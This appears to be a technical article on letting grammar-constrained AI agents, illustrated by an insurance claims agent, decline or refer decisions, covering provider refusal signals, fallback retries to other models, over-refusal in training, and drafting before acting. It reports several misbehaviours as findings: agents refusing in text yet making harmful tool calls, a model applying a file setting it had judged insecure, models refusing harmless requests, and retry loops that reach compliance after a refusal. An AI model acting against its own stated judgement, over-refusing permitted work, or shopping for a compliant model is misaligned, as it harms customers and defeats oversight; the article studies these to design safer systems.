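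The extra check appears to make the agents less accurate on harmless requests. The test included an equal number of these, and the published accuracy figures imply that the agents handled about 98% of them correctly without the check and 89% with it. An insurer would quickly notice a nine-point drop on ordinary claims, although sending those claims to a handler would cost it less than refusing them outright.

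The finding about JSON suggests an easier change for the claims agent. Constrained decoding enforces the schema whether or not it appears in the prompt, so a builder who runs an open model could describe `approve`, `reject` and `refer` in plain sentences and let the decoder enforce the JSON format. Pan and colleagues didn't test that combination, and it would be harder with a provider's tool interface that automatically adds the tool descriptions to the prompt.

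### When adding the option is enough

*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an explicit refusal option to harmful multiple-choice questions cut harmful selections from 96.7% to 6.7% in DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama picked the new option just 2% of the time, and any other refusals were in its own words.

For a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, the main problem was the lack of an option to decline. A model like Llama would need to learn what the option is for, especially under a grammar, where the mask would block the refusals it wrote in its own words.

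An insurer can find out which problem it has by adapting Lee's method. It would take claims that experienced handlers wanted to see and run each one several times under three conditions. The agent would first assess the claim in prose without tools, then have the three commands available but be free to write prose instead, and finally work under the grammar that includes `refer`.

| In prose, without tools | With commands, no mask | Under the grammar | Likely problem | What to try |
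|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Declines | Refers | None | Keep the design |
| Declines | Declines in prose | Pays or rejects | The agent doesn't use `refer` to express its doubt | Better instructions, or training on `refer` |
| Declines | Pays or rejects | Pays or rejects | The commands make the agent readier to act | Plain-text descriptions, a separate judgement first, or training on commands |
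| Pays or rejects | Pays or rejects | Pays or rejects | The agent sees no reason to decline | A better model, or a check outside it |

Adding `refer` to the grammar is enough only for claims in the first row. In the second row, the agent reaches the right decision but can't express it in the one form the mask permits. Instructions may fix that easily, as the earlier calculation for claim 4417 suggested.

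Gupta, Rodríguez and their colleagues observed the pattern in the third row. Removing the mask wouldn't help there, because the agent acts even when it is free to write a refusal. Safety reminders are worth trying first, since they reduced unsafe calls in every model tested. But even with reminders, Qwen3 still acted on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat, so some models will need training or a separate check.

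In the fourth row, training on `refer` might teach the agent to recognise more of the doubtful invoices, but only if the evidence it receives is enough to distinguish them from the others. If the scan is too small to show the blurred letterhead, the insurer needs to improve the scans first.

### Training the agent to refer

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text sometimes also reduces its harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool call. Mistral Nemo's rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes 3's by 54.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 19.6. These three models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

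The other four models became less useful. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but used the tool for only 81% of harmless requests, down from 100%. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using it for harmless requests altogether, though a builder who measured only harmful calls would have counted Granite as a success. Qwen2.5 produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once with one set of settings, so some of these failures might disappear with different settings.

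Over-refusal occurs when a model declines requests it should carry out. It can come from training data that was not meant to teach refusal. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters trained on public examples of tool use. Before training, the model called a tool on all 400 prompts in a simple test. Afterwards, it answered 374 of them without calling one. About 780 of the training examples included a statement that the assistant had no access to suitable tools, or a similar phrase, and the model had apparently learned to respond that way even when it had the right tool.

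Filtering the data fixed this problem, and the model again called a tool on all 400 prompts. But of the 240 prompts for which no tool was relevant, it made calls on 33 more than it had before any training. The filter had removed examples of justified declining along with examples of needless refusal. An insurer that deleted every referral from its training data because its agent referred too often would probably get the same result.

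Matched harmless cases, which also worked for Jain and colleagues, address both problems because the model learns from them which feature of a request should lead it to decline. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions, it began to refuse harmless ones in the same format. They then trained it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with ordinary answers, so it could tell the two kinds apart only by their content. On 60 new harmful questions, harmful selections fell from 65% to zero. On 60 new harmless questions, the model never refused, and its accuracy rose from 86.7% before training to 93.3%. The test was small and covered only one model.

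The format of the examples may matter as much as the balance between harmful and harmless ones. Nawal and colleagues also used equal numbers of each, but their harmless examples showed the model answering in text, which could be why some models stopped using the tool. For the claims agent, examples where it should decline to decide should end in `refer(4417, invoice_unclear)` rather than an apology, and examples where it should settle the claim should end in `approve` or `reject`.

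The best matches differ only in the reason for referring. To study refusal, Pan and colleagues had a language model change each of 400 harmful requests just enough to make it harmless, while keeping the same situation and tools, and then checked the results by hand. An insurer could make its blurred but payable training examples in a similar way, by correcting the total on a real claim like 4417 so that the amounts agree but the scan is still poor. If handlers would pay the corrected claim, the agent learns from the pair that a bad scan alone is not a reason to refer.

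## Refusal fields and stop reasons in provider interfaces

Instructions and training can improve how the agent uses `refer`, but only if the builder included `refer` in the grammar. Commercial providers offer one way to decline that the builder doesn't have to write. When a model or a safety filter refuses a request, the provider reports the refusal in a part of the response outside the schema. The insurer's software can therefore receive a refusal even when the schema allows only `approve` and `reject`, as long as it checks that part of the response.

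Claim 4417 is a poor example here, because safety filters aren't designed to detect blurred invoices. Suppose instead that a small firm files claim 4418 for 1,900 after a ransomware attack and attaches its technician's report, which quotes some of the attackers' code. The claim is honest, but a malware filter might stop the agent from processing it.

### OpenAI's refusal field

OpenAI introduced its refusal field in August 2024, together with schema enforcement. If the model refused claim 4418, the main part of the response would look like this:

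```
{ "message": { "refusal": "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." },
  "finish_reason": "stop" }
```

An ordinary response has the command in a field called "content" instead. The finish reason is "stop" for both a refusal and a completed payment command, so the software has to check the refusal field itself. The 2024 announcement describes that field as a string in one place and a true-or-false value in another. In the sample response it is a string, so code that tests whether the field equals "true" would miss the refusal.

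OpenAI now has two interfaces that report refusals differently. In Chat Completions, the refusal is still a field of the message. In Responses, a message contains a list of items, and a refusal is an item of type "refusal" where the text would otherwise be. Both interfaces report separately when the output reached its length limit or when a content filter stopped it for including restricted material. In either case, the JSON may be incomplete even though the refusal field is empty.

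The refusal field's behavior with tool calls is less clear. OpenAI's current guide covers only replies that follow a schema, and a separate guide covers function calling. The 2024 sample code for function calling reads the first call in the response without checking for a refusal. If a refusal left no call to read, that code would crash, which is better than making a payment but leaves the claim unresolved.

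### Anthropic's stop reason

Every successful response from Claude includes a field called stop_reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, including "end_turn" for a normal finish, "tool_use" for a tool call and "refusal". The last of these comes from safety classifiers, which are programs that check requests and output for prohibited content. For claim 4418, a refusal might look like this:

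```
{ "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "content": [],
  "stop_details": { "category": "cyber", "type": "refusal",
                    "explanation": "This request could enable cyber harm." } }
```

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms covered by Anthropic's usage policy. It says that legitimate cybersecurity work can trigger the first category. The category and the explanation can both be null, and the wording of the explanation can change, so software should check the stop reason to detect a refusal and use the explanation only for display.

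The most common mistakes probably come from treating a refusal as a success. Web servers return a status code of 200 for success and 400 or above for failure, and Anthropic sends refusals with a 200. An insurer that monitors only failed requests would not notice if the classifiers declined fifty claims in a day. Likewise, if the insurer submits 1,000 claims as an overnight batch and the classifiers decline 12, the results still list those 12 as "succeeded", although none of them contains a payment, rejection or referral.

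A refusal can also arrive after the model has written part of its output. Anthropic warns that the output may then not match the schema and tells developers to discard anything that came before the refusal. That text could include a tool call, so the payment software should wait for the stop reason before it runs any command, even one that looks complete.

Empty output isn't a reliable sign of refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns nothing after a tool result, with the stop reason "end_turn", because it treats its turn as finished. Software that checked only for empty content would record this as a refusal.

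Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered a refusal, or to clear the conversation history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. If the claims agent handled a whole day's files in one conversation, the attack code from claim 4418 could cause refusals on every later claim. Starting a new conversation for each claim avoids this.

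In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, a refused turn ends and the session becomes idle. The stop reason can be "end_turn", with the refusal marked only in the stop details. Software has to check both fields, because if it checks only the stop reason, it may treat the refusal as a normal finish.

A builder can cause refusals by accident. For example, Anthropic says that requesting a field called "reasoning" in JSON output or in a tool's arguments can trigger the reasoning category. An insurer that adds such a field to `refer` to help its claims handlers might find that the classifiers decline ordinary claims. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

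### Retrying on another model

In October 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers who saw frequent refusals could switch to an older model with different restrictions. Its interface can now switch models for individual requests. If the developer sets the "fallbacks" option to "default" and a classifier declines a request, the interface sends the request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. Some categories, including reasoning extraction, have no recommended model, so those refusals stand.

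Developers can also name up to three models themselves, but only from a permitted list. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for Claude Fable 5.1. The feature is convenient for claim 4418 because an older model may process the technician's report without refusing and approve the 1,900.

If one model refuses a request and another then carries it out, the meaning of the first refusal is less obvious. Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model according to what the model can do. The safeguards on Fable, for example, are meant to block access to "Mythos-level capabilities", those of a more powerful class of model. A weaker model's advice on malicious software may be much less dangerous than a stronger model's, so a refusal from the stronger model doesn't imply that every model should refuse.

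That argument works for dangerous knowledge but not for most domain actions. A wrongful rejection harms an honest customer just as much whichever model issues it. Trying several models in turn until one complies carries the same danger as rerunning one model. If three models each independently refused the manager's improper instruction 90% of the time, the risk of a wrongful rejection would rise from 10% with one model to 27% with all three. Related models probably fail on many of the same requests, so the real increase would be smaller, but adding models can't make a wrongful rejection less likely.

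Anthropic's feature is narrower than this example, because only a refusal by a classifier triggers a retry. If Claude itself writes a refusal or chooses `refer`, the interface returns that output without calling another model. The insurer's own retry loop has no such limit unless the insurer adds one. The loop should never treat `refer` as a failure, because it would then try other models until one overruled the referral.

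Even the final refusal can be ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a refusal after a chain of retries means that every model in the chain refused. But if the next model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the interface skips it and returns the earlier refusal, with a separate field that names a model to try. A claims handler who learns only that "the models refused" might wrongly conclude that the skipped model had also refused.

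Retries can also change which model decides later claims. For about an hour after a retry, Anthropic usually sends further requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. Those responses still include the name of the model that wrote them, but they contain no handoff marker because no model declined on that turn. This is another reason for the insurer to keep each claim in its own conversation, especially if it tested only the first model on its claims.

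With streaming, the application receives output as the model generates it. If a classifier stops the first model partway through, the second model continues from the text already written. If this also applies to output under a schema, one model could choose "approve" and another could fill in the amount. Without streaming, the second model starts again from the original request, which is better for payments.

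The claims desk could more simply do without the second model. When a refusal arrives, the insurer's own software can write refer(4418, provider_refusal), with a reason code reserved for this purpose. A handler can then see that the technician's report set off a filter, and pay the claim. The handler's time costs 50, which is little compared with the cost of a wrong decision on a claim for 1,900.

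### How a refusal gets past the mask

The mask should make a sentence such as "I'm sorry, I cannot assist" impossible under the claims schema, yet both providers say the model can still refuse. Anthropic's two accounts of how this works are hard to reconcile.

Anthropic's guide to structured outputs states that if Claude refuses for safety reasons, "the refusal message takes precedence over schema constraints" and the stop reason is "refusal". According to its streaming guide, a classifier's refusal produces the stop reason "refusal", while a refusal by the model arrives as an ordinary text response. Some input and copyright checks produce a 400 error instead.

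The two accounts are consistent if the first describes only classifiers. A classifier runs outside the decoder, so it can stop the output whatever tokens the mask allows. On this reading, the model's own refusal would have to be ordinary text, which the mask blocks. A model that would have refused the manager's improper instruction in prose would therefore have to output "approve" or "reject" unless a classifier intervened.

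If the first account also covers refusals by the model, something must lift the mask when the model begins to refuse. Anthropic doesn't explain what would lift it, whether this could happen in the middle of a command, or why the stop reason would be "refusal" when the other guide describes ordinary text.

OpenAI explains masking and refusals in the same announcement but not how they interact. The sample refusal reports 11 generated tokens, about the length of the apology, which is slight evidence that the model wrote the apology itself. The provider could allow this by adding a hidden branch to every schema, in effect writing a refusal production for the developer. The branch would begin with a special token like the one Jain and colleagues trained. If it existed only at the start of the output, the model could not refuse once it had begun a command. This design is a guess, and others could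 produce the same response.

The insurer can test the provider's refusal signal without knowing the mechanism by repeating the earlier comparison of prose and grammar-constrained output, this time with the manager's instruction and a schema that allows only approve and reject. If the model usually refuses in prose but almost never produces a refusal signal under the schema, the insurer can't rely on that signal for that kind of request.

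### Google, Apple and open-weight servers

If a content filter in Google's Gemini interface stops the prompt, the response contains a promptFeedback field and no answer, according to Google Cloud. If a filter stops the model's output, the response contains a finish reason but no content. The finish reasons that Google Cloud lists include SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT and SPII (sensitive personally identifiable information). SPII could matter more to an insurer than the other two, because claims files are full of medical records and bank details. Another finish reason, MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL, indicates a technical fault in a tool call, which the software can reasonably retry.

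Apple's Foundation Models framework, by contrast, reports a refusal during structured output as an error that the app can detect and handle. The framework gives apps access to the language model on a user's device. Its version of structured output, guided generation, makes the response fit a data type that the developer defines.

An app has no such signal when the model responds in ordinary text. In the Apple developer forum post *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, Hunter described a news app whose summaries were sometimes refusals, such as a statement that the article contained unsafe content. An Apple engineer replied that apps can catch refusals only with guided generation, and that software can't always distinguish a refusal in prose from an answer. Guided generation makes refusals easier to detect here because the refusal arrives separately from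 the data.

The signal works even for very small data types. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a developer asked for a true-or-false value and got a refusal error containing an apology. A second developer in the same thread reported that refusals of harmless requests had risen from almost none to about 30% after the update, and that about 80% of them disappeared on a retry. If these figures are typical, a single refusal from that version gives little information about the request, but a program that retried every refusal would also override the justified ones.

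Apple filters input and output with guardrails, and it reports guardrail violations separately from the model's refusals. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* reported in August 2026 that a test version of the software flagged questions about Judd Trump, a professional snooker player. A more permissive setting fixed this for plain text but doesn't apply to guided generation. Developers who use guided generation for its clearer refusal signal therefore have to accept the stricter filter.

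An insurer that runs an open model on its own server has no classifier like a provider's unless it installs one. This is easy to overlook with vLLM because its responses follow OpenAI's format and include a refusal field. In the sample a user posted in *How does `tool_choice` effect vllm?*, the field was null for both a text answer and a required tool call. Code written for OpenAI would run without error on such a server, but its refusal check might never be triggered.

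### When the developer requires a tool call

Several interfaces let the developer require a tool call, which prevents the model from declining in prose. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes a mode called ANY, which always produces a call, and one called VALIDATED, which enforces the schema for calls but also lets the model answer in ordinary language. An agent whose only tools are `approve` and `reject` would be safer in VALIDATED, provided someone reads its text replies. Google also advises asking the user to confirm any call with significant consequences before running it.

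vLLM has a similar setting called "required". In the posted sample, turning it on replaced a sentence about the weather with a tool call and left the text empty. A user's bug report, *tool_choice*, describes a worse result with the open model GLM-5.2. The model generated special tokens that the grammar didn't allow, and the server ended the request with an internal error. The insurer would then have neither a command nor a refusal, and its software should hold the claim rather than guess.

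On Claude models that accept a required call, the setting removes the model's reasoning as well as its prose, because the response starts with the call. But Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject the setting with a 400 error. Anthropic recommends the default mode with strict argument checking, which leaves the model free to write a refusal. It also offers structured outputs for a fixed JSON shape, but a builder who chooses those must again work out how the model can express its own refusal under the mask.

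| Interface | What detects the refusal | What the caller sees | Does it cover tool calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model or OpenAI's safety system; a content filter reports separately | A refusal field or item, or a "content_filter" reason | Unclear: the guide covers only replies that follow a schema |
| Anthropic, classifier | A safety classifier | Stop reason "refusal", usually with a category | Yes, including a refusal after a call has begun |
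| Anthropic, the model itself | Nothing outside the model | Ordinary text | Only if the model may write text instead of a call |
| Google Gemini | Content filters | promptFeedback, or a finish reason without content | Filters can stop the response, but ANY mode rules out a refusal in prose |
| Apple | The framework, under guided generation; guardrails report separately | A refusal error or a guardrail error | Unclear for refusals; guardrail errors can occur in sessions with tools |
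| vLLM | Nothing, unless the operator adds a detector | A refusal field that may always be null | No, and "required" removes the text |

The same stop reason can mean different things in different systems. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, its evaluation software, Inspect, records a Claude classifier's refusal as "content_filter". OpenAI uses that name for output that its filter halted, and has a separate field for refusals. An insurer that uses several providers should translate their signals into its own codes before counting them.

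### Uncertainty still needs its own option

Most of these signals indicate safety problems, while the claims agent mostly declines because of missing evidence, authority or commands. None of Anthropic's five categories covers a blurred invoice, a withdrawn claim, a missing accident date or a valid claim above the agent's limit. The manager's improper instruction comes closest, because a wrongful rejection could count as a general harm. But the instruction looks like an ordinary office message until someone compares it with the customer's payment record, so a classifier might well miss it.

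OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fit the schema. The refusal field doesn't prevent this, because it stays empty when nothing unsafe has happened. A provider's signal can therefore protect claim 4418 but not claim 4417.

The insurer therefore needs both signals. Its software should first check the provider's stop reason or refusal field, and hold the claim if it finds a refusal, an interruption or a value it doesn't recognise. If the output is complete, the software can read the command and send any `refer` to the queue for its reason code. It should carry out an approval or a rejection only after both checks.

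## Deciding in free text before acting under the grammar

Under the extended claims grammar, the agent has to choose `approve`, `reject` or `refer` as its first word, before writing anything about the invoice. Some designs let the model write freely first and apply the grammar only to the command that follows. The payment software still receives only valid commands, but the model can first compare the invoice total with the items and write that it can't tell whether the invoice is genuine.

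### Switching the grammar on and off

Banerjee and colleagues prove that if a grammar allows only a finite set of answers, a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it answers. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, such a model can't always tell whether a route connects two points in a network, though it could if it had room to write out its steps. The theorem applies to the claims language, which is finite, but it doesn't show that claim 4417 is too hard, because adding up the items on an invoice falls within the limit.

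Their remedy, CRANE, works in four steps:

1. The prompt tells the model, with worked examples, to put formal expressions between the markers << and >>.
2. The model begins writing without a mask.
3. When << appears, the decoder enforces the grammar until the model writes >>.
4. The mask comes off, and the model can continue reasoning or open another constrained span.

The claims agent might write two sentences about the blurred letterhead and then <<refer(4417, invoice_unclear)>>. On word problems whose answers are formulas, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29% with constant masking, 29% with free reasoning and 38% with CRANE. CRANE's largest gain over free reasoning was ten points, in another model. The reasoning increased Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average output from 27 tokens under constant masking to 159.

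### Writing a draft and then a command

Reddy and colleagues use two separate passes. In the first, the model answers the prompt x freely, which produces a draft y. In the second, the same model or a smaller one receives both the prompt and the draft, and writes the final output under the grammar. The grammar allows the same tokens as before, but the draft changes their probabilities. The feasible mass becomes

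α(y) = Σ p(v | x, y, output so far), summed over all v in A

In the earlier equation example, a draft that reaches 14 makes the model much more likely to write 14 in the answer field, so the mask distorts its choice less. Across six models and four tests, drafting first raised the share of outputs that were both correct and valid from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5%. On school mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B went from 15% to 39%, and Qwen2.5-14B from 86% to 95%.

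The second pass doesn't always copy the draft's answer correctly. In four models tested on harder mathematics, it kept a correct answer 73% to 84% of the time and corrected a wrong one at most 3.3% of the time. If it kept decisions to decline at the same rate, the insurer would lose three to five of the 18 declines in the earlier example, even with `refer` in the grammar. A one-word decision is probably easier to copy than a formula, but the experiment didn't test one-word decisions.

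Reddy and colleagues' method can also generate several drafts and keep the one whose final output has the highest total log feasible mass. This would be a bad rule for a claims agent without `refer`. If four of five drafts decline and one recommends payment, the rule would keep the payment draft because it makes `approve` likely. A majority vote among the drafts would favour declining, and voting was more accurate in both of the paper's comparisons.

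Researchers disagree about why a separate draft helps. Reddy and colleagues found that describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores on the harder mathematics by at most 5.2 points, while adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six other open models and attribute most of the loss to the prompt. In 36 of the 39 comparisons where a format clearly changed accuracy, the change appeared when the prompt merely asked for the format. The two studies used different models and schemas, so both results may hold.

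Both papers recommend separating the reasoning from the format. In *The Format Tax*, answering freely and then reformatting in a second call improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Built-in thinking before the visible answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, so a builder using one of them would add a free-text draft mainly to let the model decline. The first prompt should probably leave out the JSON schema, since Pan and colleagues found that schemas also weaken the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

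None of these experiments tested refusal or abstention. The closest case is a logic test used to evaluate both CRANE and draft-conditioned decoding, in which a statement can be true, false or uncertain. "Uncertain" means that the premises don't settle whether the statement is true, so it is a correct answer rather than a way of declining to answer.

### A schema that removed tool calls

The claims grammar prevents the model from writing free text and allows it only to act. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* describes the reverse in a working system for analysing trade inquiries. The agent was supposed to research a buyer with search tools and then return a report in JSON. With the schema on, it returned the report without doing any research.

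The researchers ran an inquiry about LED lighting five times under each of three conditions. With tools and no schema, all six open-weight models called a tool every time. With a schema and no tools, they nearly always produced valid JSON. With both, none called a tool, although their output still fitted the schema. The closed model GPT-5.4-mini called tools every time.

The researchers traced the cause in SGLang, a program for running models. The schema covered the whole message, as in the earlier example of a tool for contacting a claims handler, and blocked the tag that opens a tool call. In Qwen models, that tag begins with "<". The other model families probably failed for a similar reason, but the researchers traced the problem only for Qwen's format.

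The rate of tool calls stayed at zero when the prompt told the model to search, when the interface required a tool call, and after training on 6,000 examples. Training changes the scores a model computes, but the mask overrides them. Even a schema with one to three fields blocked tool calls.

The system reported no error. One output gave the buyer's background as "Simulated Web Search Results". Others correctly set a field called need_search to true, but no program acted on it. A grammar can therefore remove a whole kind of decision while every output looks valid. An insurer whose agent could refer claims only through a blocked tool might see no referrals for a month and assume the claims were easy. The insurer could check by running a claim that clearly needs a referral, once with the schema and once without.

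The researchers' solution, two-pass execution, changes when the schema applies:

1. In the first pass, the model can call tools and no schema applies.
2. The software collects the tools' results and adds them to the prompt.
3. In the second pass, the tools are off and the model writes its report under the schema.

This raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0% to 100%, and all the reports were still valid JSON. Sessions typically included five to eight calls. The study counted a session as successful if it had a tool call and a valid report, so these figures don't show that the reports were correct. The study also didn't test refusal or abstention.

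An insurer can't copy this design unchanged, because the tools run before the schema applies. A web search does little harm at that point, but if `approve` were one of the tools, the insurer would have paid the claim before the second pass began. The first pass should have only tools that read information, such as the policy record, and `approve`, `reject` and `refer` should be available only in the second pass.

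### Letting the draft cancel the command

Suppose the claims agent uses draft-conditioned decoding with the original grammar, which has only `approve` and `reject`. Its draft on claim 4417 ends, "I can't tell whether this invoice is genuine, so a person should decide." After that sentence, the model gives `approve` a probability of 0.003 and `reject` 0.001, compared with 0.03 and 0.01 without a draft. The feasible mass has fallen from 0.04 to 0.004, but because the grammar blocks every other output, the agent still approves the claim three times out of four, as it would without a draft. The draft does give the insurer a record of the agent's doubts.

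Drafting reduces distortion only if the draft reaches a conclusion the grammar can express. Otherwise, the result depends on what triggers the grammar.

| Design | When the grammar takes effect | If the draft declines and the grammar has no `refer` |
|---|---|---|
| CRANE | When the model writes the opening marker | The model can stop without writing a command |
| Nguyen and colleagues' preferred version | When the model tries to end its text | The decoder makes the model add an approval or a rejection |
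| Draft-conditioned decoding | In the second pass, which always runs | The second pass produces an approval or a rejection |
| Two-pass execution | In the second pass, after any tool calls | The final output must still fit the schema |

CRANE allows a decline by accident, because only the prompt tells the model to open a constrained span. Nguyen and colleagues criticise this because an answer may never appear in the required format. In their preferred version, the grammar takes over when the model produces the token that would end its text, so every completed output includes a valid answer. In their example, a puzzle about dancing partners, the model answers "Helga!" and the decoder makes it add the matching option, A. This is useful when one of the options matches the model's answer. But if the model has refused and left the decision to a person, the same mechanism makes it add a payment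 or a rejection.

The first pass must therefore be able to cancel the second. The simplest way is to include a decline option in the second pass. *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (2026) does this in a system that fills in medical forms. Its second step must choose from a list of values that includes "unknown", which the prompt defines as meaning that the text doesn't give enough information. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, uses a second model to extract answers and instructs it to return nothing if it finds no valid choice. It recorded "I can't fulfill that request" as a missing value instead of guessing a letter. But it recorded an empty list of choices the same way, so a missing value doesn't show whether the answer was a refusal.

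If the claims grammar includes `refer`, the draft might raise the probability of `refer` to 90%, which becomes more than 99% after the tokens the grammar forbids are blocked. The model has already written its response in its own words, so it no longer has to use `refer` in place of them. But if the second pass is free to choose, it can still approve a claim that the draft declined to decide.

A stricter design would have the draft end with a fixed line, either DECIDE or REFER. If the line is REFER or is missing, the software writes the referral itself and skips the second pass. If the line is DECIDE, the second pass runs with all three commands available, so the model can still refer the claim.

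The software can also check the command before running it. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a gate that lets a tool call run only if its preconditions hold and the agent has matched every required person or object to a definite record. Otherwise, the agent asks for clarification or defers. On claim 4417, such a gate would help only if the insurer's preconditions included a matching invoice total.

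### Drafts that don't match the action

A model can reason correctly and then act against its conclusion, just as some models refuse in text while making the forbidden tool call. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that o4-mini, acting as a computer-use agent, reasoned that one file-permission setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then applied the insecure setting.

More reasoning can narrow the gap between what a model judges necessary and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models that recognised the need for a tool also called it. For a standard version of Qwen3-235B, the share of cases in which the model recognised the need but did not call the tool exceeded the share in which it called the tool without recognising the need by 42.58 percentage points. For the version that thinks first, the difference was 1.96 points. Every task in the comparison required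 a tool, so the result shows that thinking can help a model act on its judgement, but not that it helps a model refrain from calling a tool when none is needed.

The insurer therefore needs something other than the second pass to read the draft. A program can easily read a fixed last line, but it would miss a draft that lists serious doubts and still ends with DECIDE. Another model could compare the whole draft with the command. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a suitable check for analysing agents' failures, which flags an action if its type, tool or arguments don't fit the purpose stated in the reasoning step just before it. If the insurer ran this check before payment, it could hold approve(4417, 1280) whenever the draft had called for a person. The check wouldn't catch errors in the draft itself, since a payment would be consistent with a draft that failed to account for the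 mismatched total.

A claims handler needs to see the draft only for claims that reach the queue. The draft can save the handler time there if it appears alongside the original invoice and shows which total doesn't match.

### Cost and unfinished drafts

The extra delay can be small. In Reddy and colleagues' test on 500 mathematics problems, run in batches, drafting added about 13% to the total time for Qwen2.5-7B and 36% for Llama 3.2 1B. Lee and colleagues estimate that a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, and two-pass execution also has to send the tool results again. CRANE avoids a second call but needs access to the model's token scores, which some providers don't expose. A builder without that access can make two ordinary requests instead.

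Cutting the draft short to save money removes most of the benefit. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.6% on those problems without a draft, 29.2% with a draft of up to 256 tokens and 34.8% with up to 1,024. A strict limit can also prevent the model from reaching an answer. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental decisions, found that tight token limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. Forcing a choice from the models' token probabilities only partly fixed this. The researchers then let the models finish reasoning and extracted the choice in a separate call under a schema, which made at least 96% of the responses usable. They also recorded how they obtained each answer, so readers can separate out the answers that needed a follow-up question.

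*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) identifies two faults in a system that applies its grammar after the model closes its reasoning. If the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, the answer is empty. If it skips the reasoning and answers directly, the closing marker never appears, so the grammar never takes effect. To prevent the second fault, the system restricts the first token to either the one that opens the reasoning or one that could begin a valid answer.

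If the claims agent returns an empty answer because its draft was cut off, it hasn't decided to decline. The software should still hold the claim, but under a separate reason code, so that the insurer can tell doubtful invoices from a token limit that is too low. It shouldn't force a command from the unfinished draft, because the model may not yet have reached the line where the total fails to match.

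## Measuring uncertainty when the model cannot express it in words

A free-text draft shows how the model assesses a claim, but some agents can't write a draft, and some drafts don't match the command that follows. The insurer's software can instead refer a claim automatically whenever the agent's command is too likely to be wrong. The software needs a threshold, which follows from the insurer's costs, and an estimate of the probability that the command is right, which is much harder to get.

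### How sure the agent has to be

The earlier comparison of costs for claim 4417 has a general form. If p is the probability that a command is right, L the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of a review, the agent should act when

(1 − p)L ≤ r, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − r/L

If a wrong decision costs 2,000 and a review costs 40, the agent should act only when p, its probability of being right, is at least 0.98. This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost of a review rises to 40 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 140, and the threshold falls to 0.93. An agent that is 94% sure should then act. It is wrong slightly more often than a reviewer, but the extra errors cost 20 on average, which is less than the 40 for a review. The reviewers' error rate should be measured on the claims referred to them, which are probably harder than most.

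Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), where a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the rule is to reject when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general version in which different mistakes can have different costs. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and rejects if that loss exceeds the cost of rejecting. If wrongly denying a claim cost the insurer 8,000 in complaints and compensation, the agent would need to be 99.5% sure before denying a claim but only 98% sure before paying one, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

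*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. With language models, these errors are the main difficulty.

### Telling the model the threshold

The insurer could put the threshold in the prompt and leave the comparison to the agent. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with factual questions on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

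Moon then told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. The models scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models seem to respond more to the threshold, though not accurately. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

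Payment software can compare two numbers without difficulty, so the threshold belongs there. The software could get its estimate of p from several places.

| Source | How the software gets it | Who can get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence field | The model writes a number in the schema | Anyone | The number is often badly calibrated |
| Token probabilities after blocking | It reads the probability of the chosen command under the mask | Builders who run the model, or whose provider returns these figures | They hide the probability of declining |
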